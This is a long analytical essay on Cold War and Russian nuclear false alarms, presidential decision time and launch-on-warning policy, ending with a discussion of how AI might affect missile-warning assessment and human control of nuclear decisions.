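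Gates blamed the false alarm on exercise tapes, which suggests that the call came in November 1979. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* dates the call to 3 June 1980, when a false alarm did begin in the middle of the night in Washington. The published story is also second-hand, so its exact timings deserve little weight. If it is broadly true, Brzezinski used the extra minutes to wait for more information, and he did not recommend retaliation because of a report from other sensors.

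Leonid Brezhnev complained in a message to Carter that, according to reports, nobody had told the president or the secretary of defense about the November alarm. Odom's *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert* summarises the message, which Odom dismissed as propaganda. Brezhnev's objection was reasonable if he thought leaders should supervise such moments, but an earlier call would have given Carter an alarming missile count and, for at least the first minute, nothing to check it against.

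The March 1980 alarm involved real missiles, which Soviet submarines launched from near the Kuril Islands. Test launches from there were usual, but the area where one of these missiles might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that Strategic Air Command changed its readiness at 9:30 in the evening. The threat assessment conference began two minutes later, as the airborne command post started to roll. It ended after five minutes, once officers had established that the missiles' impact points were in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. In this case the time helped directly, because it allowed officers to work out where the missiles were going.

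### The failed chip of June 1980

NORAD continually sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the early summer of 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. The chip was in the equipment that prepared outgoing messages, so the other command posts' screens showed an attack while NORAD's own screens did not. NORAD had no display showing what it was transmitting.

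A brief episode on 28 May did not lead to a conference, but the one on 3 June lasted more than half an hour. The times below come mostly from *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper in the National Security Archive.

| Minutes after the first attack display | What happened on 3 June |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200 |
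| 2 | Strategic Air Command sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference |
| 15 | NORAD judged the information false |
| 24 | The Pentagon raised the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 29 | NORAD formally reported that there was no attack |
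| 32 | The conference ended |
| 33 | Strategic Air Command ended its alert |

Long before the false alarm ended, officers had decided that the data were wrong. According to Hart and Goldwater, Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD soon after the first display and learned that NORAD had no sign of a launch. The false reports appeared only on the line from NORAD, never on the direct lines from the satellites and coastal radars. The numbers also changed in ways that did not fit the pattern of an attack, and different command posts saw different numbers.

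The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level automatically started protective measures, so an aircraft took off in the Pacific eleven minutes after NORAD had judged the warning false. A submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory could have reached the Minuteman fields before the Pentagon called its first conference. This comparison overstates the delay, because the direct lines would have alerted the Pentagon sooner in a real attack, but it shows how much time procedure could take.

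Three days later the fault recurred while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find it. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs, and within two minutes its crews were again on their way to start engines, despite the earlier failure. NORAD said there was no attack after three and a half minutes, and the conference ended half a minute later. False numbers kept appearing for another ten minutes, and Strategic Air Command waited until minute seventeen to end its alert. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a note by Odom, records that the president's airborne command post did not move this time.

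Hart and Goldwater considered the bomber alerts prudent, since the aircraft had only a few minutes to escape and needed many further orders before they could attack. They wrote that the United States had come nowhere near starting a nuclear war. In 1985 GAO, the congressional audit office, told a House committee that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" in these alarms. These judgements can both be right, because the crews reacted to a false alarm by starting their engines, which is far short of launching a missile.

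Brown was less comfortable than the senators and told Carter that the June failures had further weakened his confidence in the computer system. In response, officials made it easier to check a warning. NORAD installed a display of its outgoing messages, and *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* describes a permanent secure telephone connection between the centers for overriding false computer reports. Strategic Air Command had been sending crews to their bombers on any indication of an attack. Under the new rules, it would normally wait until NORAD expressed at least medium confidence in the warning or direct sensor data supported it.

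That last change goes against the absorption claim. Strategic Air Command accepted a slightly slower reaction to get better evidence, so it spent some of the warning time checking. But the change was to the rules for bombers, came after two embarrassing alarms, and did not remove the missile option from the war plan.

### Alarms in the Soviet Union and Russia

Two of the known Soviet alarms began, like the one in November 1979, with simulated data. Podvig describes one on 13 January 1978, when a senior party official visited a warning radar in the Soviet Far East. To show how the system worked, the unit's commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The computer processed a simulated attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven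 minutes before the missiles were due to land.

To get their missiles safely away before the first impact, Soviet leaders would have had a little over three of the seven minutes to decide, because sending the order and launching would have taken the rest. Podvig found no sign that anyone began the retaliation procedure, either then or in March 1979, when the system processed an American missile trajectory used for calibration as a real one.

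On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer at the warning satellites' control centre south of Moscow reported one American missile and, a few minutes later, several more. The alarm went automatically to the early-warning army and apparently on to the General Staff. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment and software, and they found nothing wrong. But the operators watching the satellite's pictures saw no missiles. Petrov also thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and would not come out of the blue, and he knew the system was new and unreliable. He reported a false alarm. Investigators later blamed software that had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

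Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig agrees that his report helped but thinks others would probably have recognised the alarm as false anyway. Satellite alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and there is no evidence that its officers were ready to treat this one as an attack. Even if they had, they could have obtained only the preliminary command, which would not have launched anything.

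Podvig's argument is persuasive about the procedures, but it is not enough to establish how frightened leaders would have behaved. He also assumes that they would have waited for explosions. If General Danilevich was right about the war plans, Petrov's report mattered more than Podvig's argument implies.

The alarm of 25 January 1995 began when a Norwegian research rocket, a Black Brant XII, took off from Andøya to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than any rocket scientists had launched there before, and it climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, in view of the radar at Olenegorsk. Norway's notice of the launch probably never reached the radar's operators, who apparently raised an alarm. Word of the launch reached some command centre in Moscow.

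The next day President Yeltsin said he had used his Cheget terminal to confer with military leaders. If he did, this is the only one of these alarms known to have reached the head of a government while it was going on. Podvig doubts Yeltsin's account because no knowledgeable, disinterested source has confirmed that the terminals were active that day. He also cites a message from Bruce Blair as evidence that officials demonstrated the Cheget to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Even if Yeltsin did use it, nobody has reported that he issued the preliminary command. The missing information was advance notice of the launch, which would have made the alarm unnecessary without adding any warning time.

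### Earlier warning and independent confirmation

The DSP satellites gave officers more time before impact and an independent source that was unlikely to repeat another system's mistake. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the independent confirmation helped officers more than the extra time did. If the satellites had been no faster than BMEWS but still independent of NORAD's computer, officers could have dismissed most of these alarms for the same reasons.

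| Alarm | Source of the error | What settled it |
|---|---|---|
| January 1978 | Training data | The army's command centre called it off; how it found out is unclear |
| October 1979 | One radar | No second radar confirmed it, and the impact time passed |
| November 1979 | Test data | Satellites and radars showed nothing |
| March 1980 | Uncertain track of a real missile | Impact points in Kamchatka |
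| June 1980 | Message equipment | Direct sensor data, and numbers that made no sense |
| September 1983 | Satellite software | The satellite's pictures, and Petrov's judgement |
| January 1995 | Missing launch notice | Unclear; the rocket was not heading for Russia |

The time needed to check a warning against a second source depends on where the error is. If a computer shows missiles that the satellites have not detected, operators can see the contradiction almost at once. If the satellites are wrong, radar cannot contradict them until real warheads would have come over the horizon. In an ICBM attack, that was about fifteen minutes after launch for the United States and sixteen to twenty for the Soviet Union. Petrov could not wait that long for radar, so he relied on pictures from the same satellite, which were a check on the software but not on the sensor.

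Extra minutes are therefore useful when there is another sensor to wait for. But waiting for the American radars to confirm a satellite report uses up nearly all the time the satellites added.

A rough calculation shows why the wait may be worth it. Suppose satellites give *a* false alarms a year and radars give *b*, all at random, and officers worry only when the two come within *w* minutes of each other. A year has 525,600 minutes, so:

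expected false matches per year = *a* × *b* × 2*w* / 525,600

Lynn estimated in 1969 that the satellites would produce one false alarm a year and BMEWS up to fifty. At those rates, the two systems would give false alarms within ten minutes of each other about 0.0019 times a year, or once in roughly 500 years. Either system alone would give at least one a year.

The result holds only if the errors are independent, and the command posts did not always keep them independent. In 1980, BMEWS reports reached Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon through NORAD's equipment, so a single faulty chip could generate false ones. Officers could catch the fault because the satellites and coastal radars had their own lines. Requiring confirmation can also cause officers to miss a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same officers could have recognised one if stray data had come first, since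 they might still have been looking for a broken computer when the missiles arrived.

### Alarms that ended well

All this evidence comes from alarms that did not lead to war. If one had, there might be nobody left to study it, so the record would show a run of safe endings whether the system was very safe or merely lucky. The record also contains only nine cases, which are the four American threat assessment conferences, the alarm of 6 June and the four Soviet and Russian cases. Even if these were a fair sample, the chance of disaster in each could have been as high as 28 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Counting the 147 American display conferences about possible threats would lower that limit to about 2 per cent, but most of those alarms were much less convincing.

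None of the nine false alarms happened during a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, though the autumn of 1983 was tense. Petrov could doubt the computer partly because he did not expect an attack that night. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the American alarms could have gone worse if relations with Moscow had been more strained or if Soviet missile tests had coincided with them.

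Much of the reassuring evidence also comes from the organisations that ran the warning systems. Odom wanted an outside commission after the June failures, and in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* he told Brzezinski that the Joint Chiefs and Strategic Air Command could not be left to review the problems alone.

The list of alarms is certainly incomplete. The public learned of the May 1980 episode only decades later, and the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a progress report on fixing the June fault, stayed classified until January 2025. GAO found in 1985 that NORAD's false reports had not stopped. Almost no Soviet documents about such incidents exist, so Podvig relied on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He is fairly confident that the most serious cases are known, but an alarm that a duty officer dismissed in two minutes may have left no record.

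## Have later governments tried to give leaders more time?

In May 2000 George W. Bush, then running for president, said the United States should take as many weapons as possible off "high-alert, hair-trigger status". He thought that being ready to launch within minutes had suited the Cold War, but might create an unacceptable risk of accidental launch between two countries at peace. The missiles stayed on alert through both his terms. In 2009 a Strategic Command spokesman confirmed that much of the ICBM force could still launch before an attack landed (quoted in Ford 2010, *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*).

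His father, President George H. W. Bush, had done more in 1991, when he took the Minuteman II missiles, the Poseidon submarines and the strategic bombers off alert. Ford, a former American arms control official, considers this a poor precedent because the United States was about to scrap the missiles and submarines anyway. But the United States kept the bombers and has not put them back on daily alert. Since 1991 its weapons ready to launch within minutes have been missiles, which nobody can recall once launched.

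### Obama's guidance

Barack Obama also campaigned on working with Russia to take missiles off hair-trigger alert, but he kept them on it in office. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study by the federally funded Institute for Defense Analyses, recounts the reasoning. Officials conducting the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review concluded that if the United States lowered its alert rates, an enemy would have a reason to attack before American crews could raise them again. A bipartisan commission led by former defense secretaries William Perry and James Schlesinger had rejected de-alerting in 2009 and recommended giving the American and Russian presidents more time and information instead.

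In June 2013 Obama issued nuclear planning guidance that directed the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack, because a surprise attack that could disarm the United States had become very unlikely. He also told the Pentagon to keep the ability to launch under attack. Obama went further than Reagan, who rejected relying on early launch in his 1981 directive but did not ask planners to reduce its role.

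Public evidence that the guidance changed anything is slight. Chambers and colleagues report that by 2019, training scenarios for the command system focused less on a large-scale attack against the United States. Obama's guidance should have produced that change, but they do not say that the guidance caused it.

The option to launch on warning survived mainly because the missiles stayed in their silos. The Obama administration considered a mobile ICBM to give the president more time to decide, but chose to replace Minuteman with another silo-based missile. Chambers and colleagues say the command system is designed to allow a prompt launch. As long as that is true and the missiles cannot move, a president will have the option unless someone deliberately removes it.

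### American policy in 2026

President Biden's 2022 posture review stated that the United States could launch its forces during a nuclear attack but did not rely on doing so, because enough of them could survive. The Trump administration has not announced a different policy. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, told a Senate committee that there would be no formal posture review. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, he called the declaratory policy of Trump's first term "very good". Chambers and colleagues, writing during that term, describe not relying on launch under attack as the policy of several administrations.

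By August the Pentagon was revising its employment guidance, the instructions from which commanders prepare war plans. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026) reports that Colby described the revision as a matter of the responsibilities of Strategic Command's commander and the defense secretary's authorities. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported that Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, said declaratory policy would not change. But launch under attack is an option in the war plans, so new guidance could expand or shrink it without any change in what the government declares.

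In public, the officials spoke mostly about smaller nuclear options for regional wars. Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026) reports Colby's view that a regional nuclear war is a greater danger than a surprise mass strike. Obama gave nearly the same reason for reducing the role of launch under attack, but Colby has not publicly drawn that conclusion. By law, the Pentagon must report to Congress on the new guidance before carrying it out, though the description may be vague.

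The review might affect how much time foreign leaders think they have. NBC News reported that Colby wanted to give less weight to "damage limitation", which means destroying an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used. Daryl Kimball and Xiaodon Liang argue in the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) that this requirement encourages Russia and China to launch sooner in a crisis. If they are right, dropping it could ease the pressure on leaders in Moscow and Beijing. But the American missiles could still reach the same targets, and foreign planners might pay more attention to that than to a change in guidance.

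### Finding minutes inside the process

Chambers and colleagues did their study because Congress required one in 2018. The House had wanted a study of reducing the role of launch under attack. After negotiations with the Senate, the final law required a study of increasing the president's decision time, so the researchers could recommend better procedures while keeping the option to launch under attack. They interviewed thirty-three experts, including current and former officials, and tested their ideas in a workshop and two table-top exercises. They acknowledged that many of their conclusions were subjective and that they should have spoken to more former political leaders.

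They looked for time in each part of the decision window. They expected better sensors to add little time for assessing an attack, because a missile's flight time sets the limit. Even perfect detection would add only "seconds or minutes". They saw more promise in strategic warning, which means seeing that an attack is being prepared. Officials could then start discussing a response before any missile was in the air. During the Cold War, American watch teams knew what Soviet nuclear forces did on an ordinary day and could notice a change, but this work had since declined.

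Leaders must next work out what to do. Most senior advisers have little experience of nuclear decisions and would have to learn the procedures and vocabulary while the missiles were flying. Chambers and colleagues recommended regular exercises for them and a handbook on possible crises with each nuclear-armed adversary. Officials had already rewritten the scripts for emergency conferences to make them more conversational and less like an interrogation. With these changes, a president would spend less of the same window on explanations.

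The researchers wanted the order to be sent over communications that could survive an attack. A president confident of being able to give an order afterwards would have less reason to give one in the first few minutes. Ford had reached a similar conclusion in 2010, proposing stronger command systems and missile defences so that riding out an attack would be a credible choice even if the missiles stayed on alert.

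The study is useful evidence on the absorption claim. It recommended using any time saved by better sensors to consult advisers and compare responses. It also recommended conference procedures that would make it more likely that a president could reach a decision before the ICBMs were lost. The same improvements serve both purposes, and none of the recommendations would reserve the saved minutes for deliberation.

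### An order that the president can cancel

*A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) proposes separating the order to retaliate from its execution. Winnefeld, who had commanded NORAD and served as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, worried that a president would see only two choices, launching at once or doing nothing. Under his "decide under attack" option, the president could order a response that would begin a few hours later, using submarines, bombers already in the air and any surviving ICBMs. The president would cancel the order if the alarm proved false, but the response would go ahead if the attack was real and the president died.

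The president would still have only minutes to give the order, since an attack might soon cut communications, but would then have hours to withdraw it if it was a mistake. Winnefeld's plan resembles positive control of the American bombers and the Soviet preliminary command, except that the forces would attack unless somebody stopped them. Under the other two arrangements, silence from headquarters alone would not have set off an attack.

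Winnefeld thought the danger extremely remote, because it would take a false warning, a presidential order and then the loss of either the command system or the president, with no successor available. That is right if the failures are unrelated. Suppose, using invented figures, that a false alarm convincing enough to produce an order came once a century, and that the chance of being unable to cancel the order was one in 10,000. A mistaken attack would then happen about once in a million years on average. But Winnefeld also mentions that a cyberattack could cause a false warning, and the same intruders might damage the communications needed to cancel the order. If that raised the chance of being unable to cancel it to one in ten, the average interval would fall to a thousand years. Requiring confirmed nuclear explosions before the delayed attack could begin would remove most of this risk,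 and the United States already has sensors that detect them.

Winnefeld expected critics to say that bombers already give the president a response that can be recalled. He answered that bombers are a small part of the force and rarely on alert. He also expected that some might think the ICBMs were no longer needed, and argued that they insure against a technical fault in the other weapons and allow an immediate launch. Keeping that option leaves some of the time pressure in place, because a president who was sure of the attack could still launch at once, and advisers would still have to say how many minutes remained to save the ICBMs.

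### Taking missiles off alert

De-alerting means making a physical change to a weapon so that nobody can launch it for a set time, usually many hours or days. Suppose it took a day to make a missile ready again. With thirty minutes of warning, the decision window for launching before impact would be:

0.5 hours − 24 hours = −23.5 hours, before subtracting anything for assessment

A negative window means that leaders can no longer launch on warning, so they no longer face a deadline for deciding whether to do so. The United States has not given up that option. In peacetime it aims its missiles at the open ocean, so that one launched by accident would land in the sea. Crews can change the targets quickly, and the practice does not give a president any more time to decide.

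Vladimir Dvorkin proposed a joint renunciation of launch on warning, which would leave the missiles as they are and rely on a promise. Neither side could verify the other's intentions, though each might notice if the other stopped practicing such launches. Chambers and colleagues thought lowering missile readiness would be much more attractive if Russia joined in, but Russia had shown little interest and relied heavily on land-based missiles.

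| Proposal | Effect on the decision window | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Better procedures and training (Chambers and colleagues) | Less time lost to explanations | The deadline for saving the ICBMs |
| Survivable command and missile defences (Ford) | None, but less harm in letting it run out | The launch option |
| Delayed response (Winnefeld) | Minutes to order, then hours to cancel | Immediate launch as an alternative |
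| De-alerting | No launch possible before impact | Pressure to restore the alert in a crisis |
| Joint renunciation | None physically; leaders promise not to use it | The ability to break the promise |

The prospects for a joint measure are poor. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026, and in August a Russian official said that the two governments were not in contact about nuclear arms control. On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated that day, describes American proposals for crisis communications and for notice of missile launches among the five established nuclear powers, along with several bills in Congress. None of these measures would take missiles off alert or renounce launch on warning.

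Advance notice of launches could still prevent alarms like the one in Russia in 1995. After China tested a submarine missile in July 2026 with little notice, the United States and forty other countries called for at least twenty-four hours' notice of such launches.

### The case for keeping the option

Defenders argue, as Harold Brown did in the 1970s, that the ability to launch quickly complicates an attacker's plans. Chambers and colleagues add that Russian leaders might be tempted to strike first late in a nuclear war if they thought further escalation was inevitable, and that the possibility of an American president firing hundreds of weapons within minutes could deter them. Critics reply that submarines already make such an attack hopeless. Chambers and colleagues' own findings support the critics on this point, since they judged that Russia could almost certainly not destroy a large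 part of the American force. Early launch therefore adds little deterrence, and uncertainty about whether a president would order it would make a false alarm in Moscow more frightening.

Another defence is that a president can always decline to launch, which is legally true. But Winnefeld, who had watched many exercises, thought it highly likely that a president would be uncertain in the vital minutes and might choose wrongly. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts believe the command system was designed to permit a prompt launch during the Cold War. Chambers and colleagues partly accepted the concern, since they recommended that conference procedures not press the president to decide. But they also feared that a president might hesitate and lose the chance to prevent further attacks.

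The argument about re-alerting is harder to answer. If both countries took their missiles off alert, a crisis could start a race to restore them, and the country that was ahead might attack before the other finished. Crews who had stopped training for a quick launch might also make more mistakes. This is a strong objection to de-alerting the whole force, but a much weaker one to de-alerting only the ICBMs. If submarines stayed ready at sea, an attacker would gain little by striking ICBMs that crews were still preparing.

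### Why the option lasted, and who has to wait

The United States kept the option to launch on warning after the Cold War, although its silos, which were still vulnerable, mattered less. Each American ICBM now carries one warhead instead of several, and a larger share of the force is at sea. Two presidents had criticised high alert as candidates, and one of them ordered planners to reduce the option's role, but neither removed it. This suggests that vulnerable missiles were not the only reason for the option, and that an option can remain after the fear that produced it has lessened. Keeping it required no new decision, while a president who removed it would have had to answer for any loss of deterrence.

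No nuclear-armed state has publicly adopted a rule that its leaders must wait for an attack to land before ordering retaliation. China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", a pledge reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026). That comes close to such a rule, but Chinese military writers have argued that the pledge allows a launch before impact. The Soviet procedure that Pavel Podvig describes required explosions before retaliation, but it was secret, and leaders could technically have bypassed it.

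The United States requires its officers to use some of the warning time to check that an attack is real. They can treat a warning as a viable threat only after two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites, have confirmed it. The president may then launch immediately.

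## What does the precedent imply for automated threat assessment?

American officers use part of the warning time to check one sensor against another, and AI might do some of that work in seconds. Messmer argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) that an AI model can recognise patterns faster than a person, so using one in early warning could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. In *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, Pranay Vaddi, who was responsible for arms control on President Biden's National Security Council staff, said that if AI detected an attack sooner, "maybe a president would have more time to make a more prudent decision". Chris McGuire, another former official, said in the same interview that AI would be hugely beneficial to early warning and belonged throughout the nuclear command system.

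Governments have said more about who should make the decision. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a "human in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year, and Biden and President Xi Jinping of China issued a simpler statement in 2024. Congress has encouraged the Pentagon to use AI to combine sensor data and intelligence, provided this creates no new risks for the nuclear forces. According to Vaddi, the Trump administration still requires a human in any decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these commitments, as Vaddi described them to ChinaTalk, sets a minimum time for the decision.

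### How much time could AI save?

Satellites lengthened the total warning by up to about fifteen minutes, but software cannot detect a missile before a sensor does. AI would mainly reduce the time officers spend assessing the report. It might also find a faint signal sooner, but by no more than the seconds or minutes that Chambers and colleagues expected from perfect detection.

In *Prove It Before You Use It*, a War on the Rocks article, Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023) imagine a sergeant at a Colorado warning base in 2028 who has less than two minutes to evaluate a missile warning and report it. They drew the fictional scene from open sources, but the figure is still weaker evidence than a published standard. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 suggest that the figure is about right for a crew's first report but too short for the whole assessment, which took several minutes even when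 it went quickly.

Falcone and colleagues write that planners allowed at least five minutes for the launch sequence. That left twenty-five of the thirty minutes for detecting the attack, assessing it, reaching the president and getting a decision. The Japan Times (2017) reported Bruce Blair's estimate that the president would have at most ten of those minutes. If AI assessed the warning instantly and the president received all the time saved, the window would be:

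10 minutes + 2 minutes = 12 minutes at most

The Pentagon is already asking for software that works almost this fast. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a request from the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. The unit wants results within five seconds of receiving data, preferably two. Software that did a two-minute task in five seconds would save 115 seconds. The satellites added fifteen minutes, nearly eight times as much.

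The president might not gain even the 115 seconds, because officers must still wait for radar to confirm an ICBM attack. Suppose a satellite reports the launch after one minute. A crew would finish assessing that report by minute three and AI would finish almost at once, but both would then have to wait until minute fifteen for the radar data. AI would save time only by assessing those data faster. Officials could consult the president on the satellite report alone, but the president would then spend the extra minutes considering an unconfirmed attack.

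The two-minute limit applies only to the crew's report. AI might save more time by preparing the president's briefing or laying out the options clearly. That saving is harder to estimate because it depends on how quickly frightened people can absorb what they are told.

Saving two minutes would be a large gain in the Pentagon's 3.5-minute scenario for an attack from the sea. But even instant assessment would leave at most about two minutes to reach the president and get an answer. AI would therefore make the greatest difference when there was almost no time to deliberate.

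### Where the comparison holds

| | Warning satellites | AI assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the decision window affected | Total warning | Time spent assessing it |
| Likely gain | About 15 minutes over the BMEWS minimum | Under 2 minutes on the crew's report |
| New evidence | A second physical measurement | None, only a new reading of existing data |
| Effect on launch on warning | Made it practical against ICBMs | Slightly more time for an existing option |
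| Use before formal approval | Crews practised before the option existed, by Blair's account | Military units already use AI without a common standard for checking it |
| Effect on vulnerable weapons | Offered a way to save missiles in silos | Might make submarines easier to find |
| Rule reserving the time for leaders | None | None |

During the Cold War, launch on warning entered drills and war plans before any president formally approved planning for it. Automation could spread in a similar way, because the same software can advise people or act without them. The Defense Innovation Unit has asked for alerts that could support an analyst making the decision, a person supervising the system or a fully automated process. The request covers space threats and missile defence, not nuclear retaliation. Even so, a command that bought the software to advise its analysts would already have much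 of what it needed to automate their work.

Some analysts are already using AI before their organisations have agreed on how to check it. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN on an incident that spring, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report had claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to CNN's sources, as summarised by Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about the cargo and received a wrong answer. The analyst then used AI again to write up the findings as a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board before officials checked the underlying intelligence and stopped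 the operation.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the military did not respond to requests for comment. If the account is right, officials had time to recover because a ship moves slowly and boarding it takes preparation. They would have had much less time to check a missile warning.

Governments acted earlier on the launch decision than they did in the 1970s. McGuire recalled suggesting in mid-2021 that the United States promise not to let AI make nuclear decisions, and Pentagon officials wondered why anyone would want AI to make them. The United States included the promise in its 2022 posture review, before there was much demand for automated launch. However, a promise to involve a person does not guarantee that the person will have time to question the software's output.

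The Cold War record also suggests that countries feel pressure to act quickly when their weapons are vulnerable. The United States still has ICBMs in silos, but its submarines reduce the need to launch them early. AI could weaken that protection by finding patterns in satellite and undersea sensor data that reveal where submarines are. McGuire thinks the United States cannot count on hiding such large vessels over the next five to ten years. Vaddi does not think the danger is close and points out that AI could also help submarines avoid detection. But Vaddi thinks even a 10 per cent increase in the risk to submarines might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces.

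This may be the more important lesson of the Cold War for AI. Saving two minutes would hardly change the case for launch on warning. But if leaders feared losing their submarines, they would have less reason to ride out an attack, and the old argument for firing the ICBMs early would return, stronger than before.

Officials have often claimed that the American system protects the president's time to decide. Christina Rocca, an American diplomat, told a United Nations committee in October 2007 that the forces were arranged to give the president "maximum decision time". Blair (2007) called this "patently wrong". Vaddi said in 2026 that the system had always tried to maximise decision time. Both sides have some evidence, since satellites did lengthen the time available, but no rule guaranteed that the president would receive the extra minutes.

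In a more recent example, people used AI to do more work instead of taking longer over each decision. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) discusses reports that the Israeli military used AI to choose bombing targets in Gaza. According to anonymous sources in those reports, the military went from producing fifty targets a year to a hundred a day. Some reviewers spent about twenty seconds on each target, and one source said staff felt that their superiors judged them by how many they produced.

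If these accounts are accurate, they support the absorption claim, but the Gaza case differs from missile warning in two ways. Commanders can always ask for more targets, but they cannot decide how many missile warnings will arrive. Commanders in Gaza also created the time pressure and could have relaxed it, whereas the pressure on a warning crew would come from the missiles' flight time and the wish to keep the launch option open.

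### Where the comparison breaks down

Satellites helped make launch on warning practical. The United States already has that option, so AI that saved two minutes on assessment would make it slightly easier to use. The same is probably true for Russia. China is still building its warning system, so faster assessment could help it acquire the option.

AI could also let a government automate the launch decision, which warning satellites alone could not do. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. If they are right, a government might want automation even if it saved no time. But the idea of automatic retaliation predates modern AI, as the Soviet debate over Perimeter showed. McGuire thinks the United States has little reason to automate launches because it trusts its crews to follow a president's order.

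Another difference is that a new satellite gave officers a measurement that did not depend on radar, whereas AI processes measurements that other equipment has already made. AI can therefore correct a human mistake but cannot provide independent evidence of an attack. According to a U.S. Air Force instruction for Space Force warning units, neither satellite nor radar data alone can provide unambiguous warning. If an AI program combines the two and shows officers only its conclusion, they may be unable to see when the sensors disagree.

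The earlier estimate was that satellites and radars would produce false alarms within ten minutes of each other about once in 500 years if their errors were unrelated. If both kinds of data instead passed through one program, and once a decade it made both appear to show an attack, false confirmation would be fifty times as common. The once-a-decade figure is invented, but the faulty chip of 1980 caused the same kind of problem, which officers caught using direct lines from other sensors.

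Falcone and colleagues imagine a crew without that protection. Its sergeant used to check each alarm against the raw sensor data, but the new software no longer gives access to that data. Falcone and colleagues also expect people to trust such a system too much, because of a tendency to defer to machines that psychologists call automation bias. The system would correctly report "no attack" day after day, but that record would be little evidence of how it would perform in a crisis.

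Developers cannot train an AI on real examples of the nuclear attacks it would have to recognise, so they would have to use test launches and simulations, and the simulations would depend on intelligence about foreign missiles. Falcone and colleagues worry that a model trained mostly on Russian and Chinese missiles might misread a new North Korean one. Messmer adds that peacetime data may be a poor guide to a crisis. These are reasons to doubt a single AI verdict, though AI might still avoid familiar errors better than a tired crew.

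AI can also affect decisions long before any missile is in the air. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting among AI's uses. In strategic warning, AI might save hours or days instead of seconds by detecting that an enemy is preparing its forces. Leaders could use that time to consult allies, call the other government or put their own forces on alert.

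*AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, explains how faster detection by AI could make a crisis worse. Governments can act on a warning before they understand it, because they need less confidence to take a precaution than to judge an enemy's intentions. The enemy may then see the precaution as preparation for war and respond, so each side ends up reacting partly to the effects of its own earlier moves. Faster detection would speed up this exchange even if the AI made no mistakes.

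Accurate information can also lead to bad decisions. *AI doesn't need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) describes a hypothetical exercise in which AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving. The official who receives the report is uncertain and worried, and so interprets the movement as possible preparation. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also places the danger in human decisions.

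Slovic and Lin cite as evidence an experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants imagined a winnable ground war with Iran that the United States could end sooner, without losing more troops, by using a nuclear weapon on a city. In one group, 31.6 per cent supported a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and in another, 27.6 per cent supported one that would kill two million. When participants later compared the two strikes, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one of the two rose to 40 per cent because the smaller strike now looked moderate.

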